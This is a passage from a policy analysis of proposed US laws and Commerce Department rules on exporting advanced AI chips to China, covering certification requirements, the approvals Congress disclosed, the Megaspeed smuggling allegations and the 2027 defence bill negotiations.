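Officials could honestly certify that a contract forbids military use, that inspectors may visit, and that inspectors found no misuse of the previous batch. Certifying that the buyer "will not" help the military goes well beyond that evidence. The Commerce Department would also certify only once for each licence, before the sale. Annual renewal, which Congress required for Pakistan, would at least make officials report what they had learned since the last certification.

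### Flexibility without a waiver

OVERWATCH has no waiver, presumably because its sponsors think selling the chips is itself the danger, whereas the aid to Pakistan that Reagan's waivers let continue was not. With a waiver, the president could truthfully report that a buyer had military ties and still send it the chips. The bill does give the administration several other kinds of discretion.

Commerce could change the technical limits in the chip definitions starting 24 months after it submits an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to Congress. It would have to consult the two committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote of the export-policy committee, but Congress would not vote. Raising the upper limit from 21,000 to 40,000 would let Commerce license Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that scores about 36,000. Raising the lower limits far enough would take the H200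 out of the Act's scope, so nobody would have to certify anything about its buyers.

Existing licences would end when the bill became law, and Commerce would have to refuse every new application until 14 days after it submitted the strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy and does not require Congress to approve it, so an administration could end the freeze within weeks or prolong it for years.

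The Act would also let trusted American companies ship chips to most countries, though not to China, without the usual licence if they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to screen its customers, meet security standards and keep at least half its computing power in the United States. The exemption is sensible, since a company that still controls its chips can cut off a suspicious customer. But Commerce could require either an annual audit or an annual attestation, and with an attestation it would be relying on the company's word.

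The loosest term is "adversely impact", which appears in three of the four certifications. Suppose the United States has computing power equal to 10 million H100s and China has 1 million, a lead of 10 to 1. Selling a Chinese company the equivalent of 75,000 more would cut the lead to about 9.3 to 1. An official who read the term strictly could never certify the sale, because any sale to China narrows the lead. A more lenient official could approve it because 9.3 to 1 is still overwhelming, then approve the next one for the same reason. After 14 such sales, the lead would be below 5 to 1 if the American stock had not grown.

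### The House version and the joint resolution

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House bill in December 2025. His committee approved it 42–2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill was modeled on the way Congress reviews arms sales, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026).

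Mast offered a version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has the same certifications as S. 4456 and also has no waiver. It also bars Commerce from issuing a licence if Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days of receiving the certification. The resolution could specify only the buyer and the quantity and type of chips.

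The president could veto the resolution, which limits how much this adds. He would have ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide. If he used them all, Congress would have to pass the resolution by about the eighteenth day to leave time to override him before the thirtieth. Mast's text includes no fast procedure for doing so. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and none took effect.

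Congress could also pass a law against a particular sale under the Senate version, which has the same 30-day wait.

### The existing rule for H200 chips

The Commerce Department already collects signed statements about Chinese buyers from the companies selling them chips. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and give the US government 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that licenses exports, carried this out in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau used to refuse such sales by default. It now decides case by case if the exporter makes a series of attestations, which the rule calls certifications.

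The exporter must attest that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips and that, for each product, the total computing power it is sending to China is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use and that no such user will have remote access. It must also list the remote customers it expects from China and seven other countries, and describe how the buyer will screen customers and guard the building.

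| | H200 rule | S. 4456 | Mast's June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs for the buyer | The exporter | Under secretary of commerce | Under secretary of commerce |
| Main claim about the buyer | No military use or user | Mechanisms prevent military and other support; the government has no contrary information | Same as S. 4456 |
| Who receives it | Commerce | Two congressional committees | Two congressional committees |
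| Wait before a licence | None | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Special power to block the sale | None | None | Joint resolution |
| Blackwell chips | Refusal presumed | Refusal required | Refusal required |

An independent laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be American, with no stake in the deal beyond its fee, and it can test a sample of the chips. It checks their speed and memory, so it should catch an exporter shipping a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but it does not investigate the buyer.

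That leaves the exporter's word and whatever checks Commerce makes. Under the rule, the bureau is to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the attestations by methods it chooses. The bureau's standard estimate is that the paperwork takes about 30 minutes per application, but finding out who will rent a Chinese company's servers would surely take much longer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note to exporters, warned that there would be "a price to be paid" just to collect the information.

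### The approvals that Congress disclosed

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish information about the licence applications for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The figures cover Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip from December 2025 to May 2026.

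The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's military, and together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

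The timing weakens the criticism slightly. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the figures cover. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and its share of the approved chips was about 17 percent.

Tencent is a good test of the "no information" clause. If S. 4456 had been law, the under secretary would have had to certify that the government had no information indicating military support, even though the Pentagon's public list indicated the opposite. Tencent has called its listing a mistake, and Commerce may have agreed. Alibaba's case would have been harder for Congress to judge, because the Pentagon may already have had its information in the spring without anyone outside knowing.

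The exporters' risk ratings could not help officials decide which buyers to investigate. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved user) as "low" in every application. These included Nvidia's April application to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState, citing an investigation by the *New York Times* and Strider Technologies, reported that the sister of a former Megaspeed executive owns a significant stake in the buyer's parent company. The application might still have been harmless.

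Far fewer chips reached China than Commerce approved. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who would sign the OVERWATCH certificates, told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals still show what Commerce was willing to allow. At the speeds used earlier, the 75,000 chips approved for Alibaba could together perform 10²⁵ operations in about four days.

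### Megaspeed

The certificate might not have covered sales to Megaspeed, the company that the main smuggling allegations concern. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, so Commerce would have had to certify a sale to it only if its ultimate parent company was in China or another listed country. A smuggler could avoid the certificate by buying through a company that appeared to have no such parent.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he learned in 2024 of government investigations into Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Asked at the hearing whether that had been true, he said he had not believed at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee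 testimony*). He now accepts that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he maintains that Nvidia complied with the export rules.

Huang's defence is essentially that Nvidia did not know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told the company about Megaspeed. Clear warnings in the letters would make that defence much weaker, but if there are none, senators will presumably ask why officials investigating a major customer did not tell Nvidia of their suspicions.

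A good argument for making the government sign is that an exporter can sincerely attest that it knows of no diversion while investigators suspect otherwise. An official certifying that the whole government had no information about diversion would have to find out about the investigation or risk signing a false statement.

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling more directly. It would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved it in March. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he argued that exporters need "confidence" that chips do not reach the Chinese military. Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November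 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign data-centre customers to use its own tracking software, which weakens that objection.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November addresses a related gap. It requires licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

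### The argument over flexible licensing

The administration argues that its rule already protects national security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the sales themselves as a way to strengthen it. People who favour looser controls usually argue that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they can buy them, and that a ban would push China to develop its own. Case-by-case licensing also lets officials respond as Chinese chips improve, whereas a limit written into law can stay in force after it stops being useful.

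Nvidia says its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Huang told the senators that the government sets policy, that Nvidia's job is to comply, and that no company can stop smuggling on its own, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

The sponsors reply that the chips are too useful to China's military for ordinary licensing. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved OVERWATCH, its chairman, Mast, called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and complained that Nvidia wanted to sell them to Chinese military companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, told the committee that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump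 administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

Much of this dispute depends on whether access to American chips would slow China's own chip industry. One of the better ideas in S. 4456 is its requirement that the Victory Strategy include an answer to that question. Unfortunately, the secretary of commerce, whose department approved the H200 sales, would lead the work.

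### The final defence bill

The House passed its 2027 defence bill without the chip provisions. News of Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive then strengthened support for the provisions in both parties, according to Lau and colleagues. American intelligence officials reportedly consider the executive a Chinese intelligence asset. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to put OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act in the final bill. The bill would also include a third measure, on chipmaking equipment.

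Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported this on 4 December, citing people familiar with the negotiations, who said the three measures had undergone "minimal changes". Leaders had not released the text and neither chamber had voted on it, so OVERWATCH was not yet law. Its chances of passing were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China.

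The ban on Blackwell-class chips would now last at least 18 months, down from at least two years in the version Mast's committee approved in January. The measure also has new provisions against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips in other countries. Eastland does not mention a waiver, but negotiators could have added one and still described the changes as minimal, because a waiver clause can be a single sentence.
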